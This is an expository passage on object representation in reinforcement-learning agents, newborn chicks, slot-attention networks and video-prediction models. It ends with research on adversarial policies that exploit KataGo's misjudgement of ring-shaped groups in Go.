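The weak results in Animal-AI don't mean that RL agents can't learn to find hidden things. In *Towards mental time travel*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained agents to do this in a virtual room with three identical boxes. While the agent stood still, an object jumped out of each box in turn and went back in, with a delay of up to 30 seconds after each one. The lids closed, and the agent had to turn its back on the boxes, for a reward of 0.3. It then got an instruction such as "go to the box containing the duck"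 and earned a reward of 1 for choosing correctly.

The successful agent used a *hierarchical memory*, which stores the past in chunks of 16 steps, each with a short summary. To recall something, the agent first compares its current input *x* with the summaries *S*, then looks in detail at the few chunks that match best:

$$R = \text{softmax}(Q(x) \cdot S), \qquad \text{recalled} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} R_i \,\text{Attend}(x, C_i)$$

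*Q* is a learned transformation of the input, R_i is the relevance of chunk *i*, and C_i is the full content of that chunk. Softmax turns the match scores into positive numbers that add up to one. In the box task, *k* was 8.

Agents with this memory learned to find the right box even with the longest delays. Agents with a transformer memory that looks back over a fixed window learned the version of the task that had no delays, though more slowly. With 30-second delays, they barely beat the one-in-three success rate of guessing, even after twice as much training. Agents with an LSTM, an older design that compresses the past into a fixed-size state, didn't learn even the shortest version.

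Besides memory, the agents needed training to reconstruct each image and instruction from their internal state. Lampinen and colleagues found that the agents couldn't learn the tasks without this training, so reward for choosing the right box evidently wasn't enough to teach them what to store.

These results show that an agent can keep track of which object is where for well over 30 seconds without seeing any of them, but not that it expects objects in general to persist. The agent had practised this task many times, and neither the boxes nor their contents moved while hidden. It could therefore succeed by using the fraudsters' rule and remembering that the duck last appeared at the left-hand box.

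Researchers could test for a more general expectation about hidden objects by changing how they are hidden, without retraining the agent. For example, they could swap two closed boxes in full view, or let the duck climb out and walk behind a screen. After the swap, an agent that had learned only to return to where it saw the duck would go to the wrong place, but one that had learned something about hidden objects should follow the box. Passing would still be only behavioural evidence, but it would be harder to explain as a habit from training.

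### Raising chicks and agents with one object

Children come to these games with years of experience, so comparing them with agents can't separate differences in learning from differences in what they have seen. Testing newborn chicks avoids much of this problem, because experimenters can control everything the chicks see from the moment they hatch. Chicks can walk on their first day, and they *imprint*, which means they become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see and try to stay near it. Experimenters can therefore measure recognition without training the chicks to respond.

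The psychologist Justin Wood's laboratory hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. The only solid-looking object the chick sees is a virtual one on these screens. According to *Computational origins of shape perception*, a later study that used the same kind of chamber, the chicks are fed grain because it doesn't keep a fixed shape and so doesn't behave like an object. Infants likewise fail to track piles of sand as objects.

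Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) took results from one of these experiments and raised artificial agents in a virtual copy of the chamber (*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*). For a week, each chick had seen one object rocking back and forth through 60 degrees. In later tests, one screen showed this object, from either the familiar range of angles or one of 11 new ranges, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour.

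The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angles at which the chick had seen the familiar one. In most tests, this made the unfamiliar object's image closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had grown up seeing than the new view of the familiar object was. A chick would therefore tend to go to the wrong screen if it compared images instead of recognising the object.

The agents learned by PPO from 96 × 96 images for a million steps. They got no reward from the environment, only an internal reward for novel input, like the curiosity-driven agent in the platform game. Each agent used one of three methods to compute this reward. There were 26 agents for each combination of method and rearing condition, or 312 in all. The researchers then froze the networks and gave each agent 480 test trials.

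| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average time near the familiar object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object across views | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, as an agent would if it had learned how its own object looked from particular angles. This was the more common of the two outcomes, but about three quarters of the agents showed neither pattern clearly. The agents also differed a lot from one another, although they had the same architecture and were raised in the same simple rooms, whereas most chicks ended up behaving alike.

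The recognition test only works if the agent prefers to be near its object, and most of the agents had no such preference. That can't explain the whole gap, because even if all the agents that recognised the object were among the 37% that had imprinted, only about 14% of the imprinted agents would have recognised it.

The experiment matched what the agents saw to what the chicks saw after hatching, but their starting points differed. The agents began with random weights, whereas a chick hatches with a brain that has developed in the egg under the control of its genes. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a difference between chicks and agents comes from their starting points, their learning methods, or both.

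### Networks that recognise the object

Pak and colleagues suspect that the agents' weakness is mainly in their later parts, such as memory and decision-making, rather than in their vision. In earlier work they cite, convolutional networks like the ones in these agents learned, without labels, to recognise objects across views in the same environments.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, a later study from the laboratory, supports the claim about vision. The chicks' sparse visual world was enough for its networks to learn features that let them recognise familiar objects despite large changes in appearance. Some of the networks learned to give similar descriptions to images that closely followed each other in time. Such images usually show the same thing, so a network trained this way can learn which changes in appearance to ignore.

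This narrows the gap for vision but not for agents, which may not use everything their networks represent. It's unclear whether the agents that failed had learned such features, since their vision had developed under a different training objective and Pak and colleagues didn't examine their activations. A probe trained to identify the object from some angles and tested on others would help to show whether the agents lacked these features or had them but didn't use them. If the probe worked in the agents that failed, the problem would be in how they use what they see.

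In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, the laboratory raised some chicks with ordinary virtual objects and others with line drawings of the same objects. The chicks recognised the objects with surfaces but not the line drawings. This fits Spelke's proposal that infants begin with surfaces and group them into objects, but it also means that object recognition in chicks isn't a perfect model of object recognition in adult humans.

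### Chicks in a world where hidden objects teleport

A five-month-old infant has seen many objects disappear behind others and reappear, so infant experiments can't easily show whether that experience is necessary for object permanence. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks for four days with a single moving object and nothing that could hide it, in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. They then tested what the chicks did when two screens rose from the floor of the virtual room and one hid the object.

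In some trials, the object moved behind a screen. All eight chicks spent more time near that screen than near the other during the first minute. In harder trials, one of the screens moved to the centre, covered the object and carried it back to the side. Seven of the eight chicks preferred the correct screen. A chick that went to where the object was last visible would have gone to the centre, so the chicks weren't using the fraudsters' rule in its simplest form. But only one screen moved in these trials, so a chick that followed whatever had moved last would also have passed.

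In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in a natural world, where an object that went behind one of two screens was still there when the screens came down. Another four grew up in an unnatural world, where the object always turned up behind the other screen. They saw this happen thousands of times. In the tests, the screens never came down, so the chicks got no further evidence about where the object was.

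All eight chicks spent more time near the screen that the object had gone behind. The unnatural world was just as predictable as the natural one, but the chicks raised in it didn't learn to search on the other side. There were only four chicks per group, but each completed many trials and all behaved the same way, so the basic result is probably sound.

Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. They suggest that waves of spontaneous activity in the embryo's retina may train the brain, because these waves are connected patches that move along continuous paths, as objects do. They allow that experience may also matter. In earlier experiments, chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place had impaired object permanence.

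Byrnes (2024), in *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, offers a different explanation. The superior colliculus, which Spelke links to newborns' perception of the rod, may contain a map of places worth approaching. If the marks on this map remain after an object disappears and move with motion in the image, a chick would go to the right screen without having learned anything about objects, before or after hatching. Byrnes presents this as a hunch, but it would explain why thousands of contrary examples had no effect.

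The second experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Chicks from both worlds went to where the object had disappeared, but they could have done so without expecting it to be there. The harder trials from the first experiment might have helped, but the chicks from the unnatural world didn't do them.

An agent raised in the same two worlds would probably learn either rule if it had a good memory and a reward for reaching the object, since ordinary RL has no built-in bias towards worlds in which things stay where they are. The agent's activations would be easier to interpret in the unnatural world, where the object never reappears in the place it vanished. A probe could then show whether the agent has a unit that marks where the object vanished or one that marks where it will reappear, which can't be distinguished in the natural world because the two places are always the same.

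## Agents built to represent objects

The agents that failed to track hidden fruit or recognise a rotated object had to learn about objects from experience. A designer can instead build object representations into an agent, so that one part of the network represents the ball and another represents the paddle. This should help the agent learn and help a supervisor find where the network represents the ball. Whether the part intended for the ball does represent it depends on how the agent acquires its object representations.

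### Three ways to supply objects

The usual methods differ in who decides where one object ends and the next begins.

- *A list.* A program reads the objects and their positions from the game's memory, or finds them by colour. EMPA and the SCoBots got their objects from lists. The programmer decides what counts as an object.
- *A pretrained segmenter.* A network that has already learned to outline objects, such as SAM 3, processes each frame before the agent sees it. The boundaries come mostly from the people who labelled its training images.
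- *Slots.* The agent's network contains several vectors, called slots, and learns to divide the image among them without labels. The division depends on the network's design and its training images.

Only slots can show whether a human-like division arises without people supplying it. When an agent does well with a list of objects or a segmenter, this shows that the objects humans recognize are useful to it, but not that it would have found them itself.

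### Objects and relations

RL researchers usually describe a game as a *Markov decision process*, which is a set of states with rules for how each action leads from one state to the next. In the simplest version, a state is just a label, so learning about one state doesn't help with any other. In 2008, Carlos Diuk, Andre Cohen and Michael Littman proposed *object-oriented* decision processes, in which a state is a collection of objects. Each object has a class, such as "taxi" or "wall", and attributes, such as a position. The effect of an action depends on relations between objects, such as whether a wall is directly north of the taxi.

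Suppose a taxi drives around a 10 × 10 grid. An agent that treats each square as a separate state has to learn what "north" does in all 100 squares. An agent that represents objects and their relations needs only two rules for "north": the taxi moves if there is no wall to its north, and otherwise it stays where it is. These rules also work on any other grid.

The relation matters as much as the objects. A list that puts the taxi at (3, 7) and a wall at (3, 8) contains the same facts, but the agent still has to learn that only the difference between the two positions matters. Many later agents received such lists.

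### Object masks in Frostbite

In the Atari game *Frostbite*, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo, avoids dangerous animals and can eat fish for extra points. In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) gave Rainbow, an agent that improves on DQN, eight extra images per frame, called masks. Each mask marked where one kind of thing was, and a program made the masks using colour and screen position. Davidson and Lake changed only the agent's first layer, so that it could accept the masks.

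The table gives average scores for ten agents per condition. A day means 24 hours of play at human speed.

| What the agent received | After 1 day | After 4 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 2,443 | 7,102 | 9,748 |
| Pixels and eight masks | 2,352 | 10,066 | 14,277 |
| Eight masks only | 2,428 | 9,761 | 14,698 |
| Pixels and one mask for everything that moves | 4,426 | 9,688 | 13,169 |

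The eight masks eventually raised the score by almost half. Extra filters didn't help an agent that received only pixels, so the larger first layer doesn't explain the gain. But the eight masks didn't speed up the first day of learning, so they don't explain why people learn such games in minutes. Only the single mask for moving things helped early on. Davidson and Lake point out that infants also start by grouping what moves, but the mask may have helped because a simpler input is quicker to learn from.

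The team then blanked out one mask at a time in the trained agents. Scores collapsed without the mask for the player, the land, the floes or the igloo, even when the agent could still see them in the pixels. The agents evidently relied on the masks and hadn't developed a second way to detect these objects, as the CoinRun agent had for buzzsaws. This reliance would make them easier to supervise. Blanking out the fish raised the median score of the masks-only agents, perhaps because they stopped chasing fish and finished more igloos.

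In another test, the team surrounded the player with aliens from *Space Invaders*, which the agents had never seen. Agents with masks gave the scene a high value if the aliens were in the fish mask and a low value if they were in the mask for dangerous animals. The aliens' appearance hardly mattered. These agents therefore treat whatever the program puts in the fish mask as a fish, so their category matches the human one only if the program identifies fish as humans do.

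The masks didn't give agents a good understanding of every new situation. When the team stranded the player on a floe among crabs, agents valued a scene with an escape route only slightly more than scenes of certain death. The masks also show kinds of objects rather than individual ones, so all the fish share one mask.

### How slots divide an image

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn et al., 2020) introduced *slot attention*, the most common way to learn objects without labels. A convolutional network first turns the image into vectors *x*, each describing what is at one place in the image and where that place is. The slots *s* start as random vectors and compete for these places over several rounds, usually three.

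In each round, the network scores how well each place *i* matches each slot *j*, and turns the scores into shares:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Here *k* and *q* are learned transformations that produce vectors of length *D*. The shares of each place add up to one across the slots, so if one slot takes more of a place, the others get less. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the places and updates itself:

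$$u_j = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{l} A_{lj}}\, v(x_i), \qquad s_j \leftarrow \text{GRU}(s_j, u_j)$$

Another learned transformation, *v*, selects what to copy from each place. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a small network, combines a slot's old content with the new average. *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes the process as a learned form of soft k-means clustering, with the slots as cluster centres.

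A decoder turns each slot into a partial picture and a mask showing where that picture belongs. The model adds the masked pictures together, and training reduces the difference between the result and the original image.

For example, suppose an image has four places, two on a red ball and two on a blue box. Each red place has the vector (2, 0) and each blue place has (0, 2). Slot 1 starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot 2 at (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that *k*, *q* and *v* leave vectors unchanged, omits √D and replaces each slot with its weighted average instead of using the GRU.

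In the first round, a red place has a score of 1.2 with slot 1 and 0.8 with slot 2. Slot 1 therefore gets a share of that place equal to e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.8) ≈ 0.60. Slot 1's new value is about (1.2, 0.8), which favours red more strongly than before.

| Round | Slot 1's share of each ball place | Slot 1's share of each box place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
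| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Slot 1 ends up with the ball and slot 2 with the box, although neither began with a specific role. The slots need random starting values because if both had started at (0.5, 0.5), each would have kept half of everything. Random values aren't always enough, because slots can become similar during the updates and are then hard to separate (*Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs*, 2023).

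Locatello and colleagues tested how well the slots divided computer-generated images of simple solids into objects, ignoring the background. The slots scored 98.8, where 100 is perfect agreement with the correct division and random grouping scores about 0. A network that filled the slots with ordinary layers scored 60.4.

### Where slots and people can disagree

Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files because any slot can hold any object. The two are similar in format, but an object file stays attached to a thing as it moves, while the original slot attention divides a single still image. It therefore can't use common motion, the cue four-month-olds depend on.

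In the example above, suppose all four places belong to one ball that is half red and half blue. The vectors are the same as before, so the slots divide the ball in two. Real networks also use position, which makes this mistake less likely, but nothing in the training objective requires a slot to contain a connected body. The slots learn whatever division makes images easy to rebuild, which might put a whole robot hand in one slot or each finger in its own.

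The number of slots, which the designer usually fixes in advance, also affects how the agent divides the world into objects. With too few slots, two things have to share one, and with too many, one thing may be spread over several. *When Slots Compete* proposes merging slots to deal with this, and *MetaSlot* (2025) aims to remove the fixed number.

Textured and realistic scenes are harder still, because a single object can contain many colours and patterns. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) describes this difficulty as a major barrier to using its slot-based agent in the real world. For more realistic images, the agent uses slots trained to reconstruct the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels.

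The researchers also had to keep each object in the same slot from frame to frame, since slot attention assigns objects to slots at random. They did this by starting each frame's slots from the previous frame's. This helps, but when an object passes behind a screen, its slot no longer represents anything visible and may switch to a different object.

### Slots in reinforcement learning

Good segmentation doesn't guarantee that slots are useful to an agent. Yoon, Wu and colleagues tested this on five tasks in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Four take place in a flat scene of coloured shapes, where the agent is a red circle.

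| Task | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Object goal | reach a blue square without touching anything else |
| Object interaction | push the blue square into a corner |
| Object comparison | reach the one object that has no duplicate |
| Property comparison | reach the one object with a unique colour or shape |
| Object reaching | touch a blue object with a robot finger before touching any other |

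The team pretrained several slot models on images of such scenes, then trained agents on the slots with PPO for two million steps. The best slot model was SLATE, which combines slot attention with a more powerful decoder. For comparison, other agents used a convolutional network trained by reward, a grid of image patches, or pretrained networks that compress the image into one vector. Others received the true list of objects.

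On the object goal task, most agents succeeded more than 80% of the time, so slots gave no particular advantage. On the object interaction task, SLATE and the ordinary convolutional network both succeeded about 80% of the time, while the other slot models failed.

Slots made a big difference on the two comparison tasks. SLATE succeeded about 98% of the time, close to the agent with the true list, while the agents with one vector or a grid of patches failed. The grid agents compared their pieces of the image with the same kind of transformer as the slot agents, so to succeed, an agent needed pieces that corresponded to objects.

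The agents also needed a way to compare the pieces. When the team replaced SLATE's transformer with ordinary layers, success on object comparison fell from 98% to 24%, and on object interaction from 79% to 3%. On the object goal task, where the target never changes, success fell only from 98.5% to 90%.

Another agent's network was designed to represent separate objects but was trained only by reward. It succeeded about half the time on the comparison tasks. Yoon and colleagues suggest that rare rewards gave it too little information to learn what the objects were. This fits the results from agents trained on Atari. Reward alone may not teach a network to represent objects separately, even when its architecture allows it to.

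Slot agents usually did better than agents with the true list when the comparison tasks included new colours. Agents with the list fell from almost 100% to 30% or less. The list gave each kind of object an arbitrary number, so the agents couldn't interpret a number they hadn't seen.

In the robot task, SLATE sometimes split objects between slots and didn't capture the finger accurately. Its agent still learned faster and succeeded more often than the others, including the one with the true list. The averages cover only three training runs, but they suggest that slots can be useful without matching human objects. So a supervisor can't use an agent's success as evidence that each slot holds one thing.

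### World models made of slots

Newer agents use slots to predict what will happen next. ObjectZero, the agent that Vakhitov and colleagues built, predicts each slot's next state from its current state, the action *a* and the influence of every other slot:

$$\hat{s}^{\,i}_{t+1} = \text{node}\Big(s^i_t,\; a_t,\; \sum_{j \neq i} \text{edge}(s^i_t, s^j_t, a_t)\Big)$$

In ObjectZero, an "edge" network calculates how one object affects another, and a "node" network combines these effects. ObjectZero then searches through possible futures to choose an action. On two simulated robot tasks, touching the right object and lifting a block, it did better than most of the other object-based agents. But it only matched EfficientZeroV2, which plans in the same way without dividing the scene into objects.

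*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) reports more success with STICA, an agent that learns its slots and its world model together. STICA averaged 12.4 points on eight navigation tasks with a first-person camera, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3. It also pushed the blue square into the corner in 33% of attempts, compared with DreamerV3's 16%.

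The slots alone seem to explain little of this gain. In tests on two of the navigation tasks, an agent that used slots only in its world model did marginally better than a similar agent with an undivided world model. Performance improved more when the policy also processed the slots separately, and again when another network estimated how relevant each slot was to the decision.

STICA's division of the scene is also partly designed. A separate vector holds whatever stays the same in every image. Nishimoto and Matsubara expect this to include the layout of the room and the agent's own body. Grouping these together makes sense for prediction, but a person wouldn't group their body with the floor.

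*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives more direct evidence that relations between objects matter. Its world model learns which objects are affecting each other at each moment, such as a robot arm and a kettle. The agent succeeded 81% of the time on household robot tasks. Success fell to 63% when the model treated every object as always affecting every other, and to 58% without the high-level policy that chose which objects to bring together.

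The same team used linear probes to check what the slots contained. Dividing a pretrained network's features into slots made position and velocity easier to decode, but colour and shape harder. An extra training step that separated fixed properties from changing ones corrected this. So even a slot that represents the right object may leave out properties a person would consider essential.

### Unfamiliar colours in robot tasks

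If an agent keeps its target in a separate slot, changes to other objects shouldn't confuse it. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) tested this in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, using simulated robot arms that learned by imitating 2,000 recorded demonstrations per task rather than through RL. They compared slots designed for video with R3M, a pretrained network that encodes the whole image as one vector. The table gives success rates for pushing a red cube to a target.

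| Test scene | R3M | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 88% | 69% |
| Other objects in new colours | 26% | 55% |
| New background colours | 70% | 60% |
| Other objects in new sizes | 76% | 56% |

R3M was better in three of the four scenes, but new colours on irrelevant objects hurt it far more. The slots had a clearer advantage when the robot had to pick up the cube and hold it at a set position, succeeding 56% of the time compared with 0% for R3M. No robot managed to put the cube in a bin.

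The slot model was trained on recordings of these tasks, while R3M was trained on other data, so some of the difference could come from familiarity with the scenes rather than from using slots instead of whole images.

### Positions relative to the player

The most detailed test of relations uses Atari games and avoids the problem of finding objects. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on lists of objects taken from the game's memory. Some lists gave each object's position on the screen. Others gave its position relative to one chosen object, the *anchor*, which was usually the player:

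$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \Delta v_i = v_i - v_{\text{anchor}}$$

In the game *Asterix*, for example, the player might be in row 1, column 0, with a cauldron to collect in row 1, column 5. Later the player might be in row 3, column 4, with a cauldron in row 3, column 9. In both cases the cauldron is five columns to the right in the same row, so the relative list is identical. The best move is also the same, so the agent has to learn it only once.

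The team calls these lists ORCA (Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor) and a transformer that uses them ORBiT. They trained five kinds of agent with PPO on 13 games, with five runs of each. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human player. The table gives the average of the middle half of the scores. The last two columns show how much performance fell when the team changed the game with variations from the HackAtari suite or shifted the whole picture within the frame.

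| Input | Network | Score | Loss on altered games | Loss on shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | convolutional | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Screen positions | ordinary layers | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
| Screen positions | transformer | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Relative positions | ordinary layers | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Relative positions | transformer (ORBiT) | 1.10 | 4% | about 1% |

Both agents with screen positions did worse than the agent with pixels, even though they received a perfect list of objects. They had enough information to work out the relations, but had to learn how. The result for shifted pictures follows from the design, because moving everything by the same amount leaves the relative list unchanged.

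Relative positions helped the transformer much more than they helped the ordinary layers. One likely reason is that ordinary layers receive all the positions in one list, so a weighted sum can subtract the player's position from the cauldron's, while a transformer starts with a separate vector for each object and has to learn to combine them. In *Boxing*, the transformer with screen positions scored −11 and ordinary layers with the same list scored 93, so screen positions alone can't explain the transformer's low score.

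A few games account for much of ORBiT's advantage. Its average score in *Asterix* was 213,542, compared with 10,848 for the transformer with screen positions. In *Pong*, ORBiT scored 13 points and that transformer scored 18, perhaps because the court's fixed edges matter there. The pixel agent was the best of the five in *Ms. Pac-Man*. When the team changed the maze in that game, ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214.

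When the opponent in *Pong* was invisible, agents given screen positions fell from 18 points to about −20, as the SCoBots had, while those given relative positions played as well as before. It isn't obvious why the relative-position agents didn't learn to follow the opponent's paddle, which is as easy to track in relative terms as the ball is. The pixel agent also kept its score of 17, whereas pixel agents in the earlier experiments had collapsed. The new study doesn't explain this difference, but the difference suggests that whether an agent learns to follow the opponent depends on details of training as well as on its input.

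The choice of anchor was crucial. In a simple game called *Tag*, the agent has to catch a moving target among five moving distractors. The table gives the number of catches in 500 steps.

| Transformer's input | Catches |
|---|---|
| Relative to the player | 22.4 |
| Relative to the target | 20.7 |
| Relative to a fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| Relative to a distractor | 0.7 |
| Absolute positions | 1.8 |

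The agent still did badly with positions relative to a landmark, even though these don't change when the whole scene shifts, so that property alone doesn't explain the benefit. The list also has to contain the relation the agent needs for its decision. In table football, Derstroff and colleagues used the ball as the anchor, and ORBiT conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals to the transformer that used absolute positions.

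In all these games, someone chose the anchor by hand and the objects came from a source that made no errors. If a detector missed the anchor, the whole list would be meaningless.

Relative positions also change what a supervisor can read from the list. The ball's entry gives its distance from the paddle, so the supervisor also needs an entry for something fixed, such as a wall, to find the ball's place on the screen. When the player moves, every still object in the list appears to move the other way. Infants in the moving chair, by contrast, grouped surfaces by how the surfaces moved through the room. But people often describe where things are relative to themselves, so a list of relative positions isn't necessarily less humanlike than a list of screen positions.

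### Networks that only watch

Infants are surprised when objects vanish or pass through each other, and researchers have run similar tests on networks that learn by predicting video. PLATO, a network from 2022, receives a separate outline for each object and a record of which outline is which from frame to frame. It learns to predict the next frame from the objects' past states and their interactions. Its surprise at a video is the total error of its predictions:

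$$\text{surprise} = \sum_t \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert^2$$

PLATO's designers tested it on possible and impossible videos made from the same frames in different orders, so no single frame could show which video was impossible. A network passes if its predictions are less accurate for the impossible videos, and guessing would score 50%. The table compares PLATO with a network that had the same capacity for representing images but encoded the whole scene in one vector.

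| What the impossible videos violate | PLATO | One vector for the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Objects follow continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects keep their direction | 73% | 69% |
| Hidden objects still exist | 68% | 51% |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

PLATO also passed versions of the rotating-screen test with objects and movements it hadn't trained on. It needed only about 28 hours of video to do well. An untrained version showed no surprise at impossible events, so the object outlines weren't enough by themselves.

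V-JEPA, a video network without slots or object outlines, learned basic physics, although these results seemed to show that a network needs separate objects to do so. It learns to predict the features of missing parts of natural videos instead of their pixels, and the features are themselves learned. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA could tell plausible videos from implausible ones, such as one in which a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears, without training on any of the test collections.

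The two results are compatible. PLATO's advantage over the undivided network was smaller when the training videos were more like the tests. Built-in objects may therefore help most when a network has to generalise from limited experience, and wide experience may partly replace them. How much intuitive physics a network can learn from video alone is still disputed. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, argues that video may not be enough.

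V-JEPA's success also doesn't show that it lacks object representations. The test measures only its predictions, so it may have learned object-like units that nobody designed. To find out, researchers could look for a unit that tracks the hidden ball, change the position encoded in its activations, and check whether the network then predicts that the ball will reappear somewhere else.

Neither network chooses actions or earns rewards, so these tests can't show what an agent would do with the same knowledge. An agent built on V-JEPA could start out able to predict hidden objects well and still learn to follow the opponent's paddle in Pong. But if it ignored fruit that had rolled behind a wall, researchers could find out whether the video network's predictions or the policy was at fault.

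## Groups of stones in Go and concepts in chess

A network can detect fruit and cheese by colour and shape, but the most important units in board games often have no characteristic look. In Go, a group of stones can have any shape, and its survival can depend on a stone far away. The strongest Go and chess programs learn by playing against themselves and usually beat the best humans, so they are a good test of whether strong play leads to the same units that humans use.

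### What makes a group alive

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that are connected along the grid's lines form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and when a group has no liberties left, all its stones come off the board together. Stones belong to the same group because they are connected, similar to how infants use cohesion to pick out objects.

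The table shows a corner of the board, with row 1 and column 1 at the edges.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | empty | black | empty | black | white |
| Row 2 | black | black | black | black | white |
| Row 3 | white | white | white | white | white |

The six black stones form one group with two liberties. White can't play on either, because a stone there would have no liberties and the black group would still have one. Players call these enclosed points *eyes*. A group with two eyes is *alive*, meaning the opponent can't capture it. Without the black stone in row 1, column 2, the eyes would merge into one space of three points, and White could kill the group by playing first on the middle point.

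### Rings that strong programs misjudge

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores continuations. The amount of search is counted in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

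The team trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early. The team blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker, which found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates groups.

The new attacker first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

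| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it doesn't beat KataGo by playing well. More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. The team gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it still had one last chance to save the game, and it chose a losing move every time.

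People can use the same trick. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Programs other than KataGo share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best humans almost never beat.

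### Why a ring might confuse a network

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested a cause in comments on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point receives information only from nearby points. Such a network could count liberties by passing messages along a group. Each stone would add its own liberties to the number arriving from one side and send the total to the other side.

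Suppose a line of stones has three liberties, one next to the middle stone and one further along on each side. The middle stone receives 1 from the left and 1 from the right, adds its own 1, and gets the correct total of 3. If the ends join to form a ring with the same three liberties, each message can travel all the way round. After one lap, the same stone receives 3 from each side and gets 7. After two laps, it gets 13. This overcounting would make a group that is about to die seem to have plenty of liberties.

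To avoid counting liberties twice, the network would have to keep track of which ones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simpler method almost always works. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right, though he had no direct evidence that the network counts this way.

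There is better evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu reported that editing a position to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the group inside stays surrounded.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of similar positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring without changing the best move or the fate of any group. Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 changed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the team compared the original network with one that had trained on ring positions, but not when a stone was moved in a position where the ring was already broken.

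These channels are therefore linked to rings, but they may only pass on an earlier mistake, since the two networks began to differ clearly around layer 21. The team also didn't edit the channels. If the channels cause the misjudgement, replacing their activations with those from the broken-ring position should correct KataGo's estimate.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its training games. The original attacker soon won very few games against the new networks, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

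*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. In the first, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The second replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

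| Repair | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers still used rings. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but people find them all about equally easy to defend against. The repaired networks had learned to handle the rings from their training without learning what the rings had in common.

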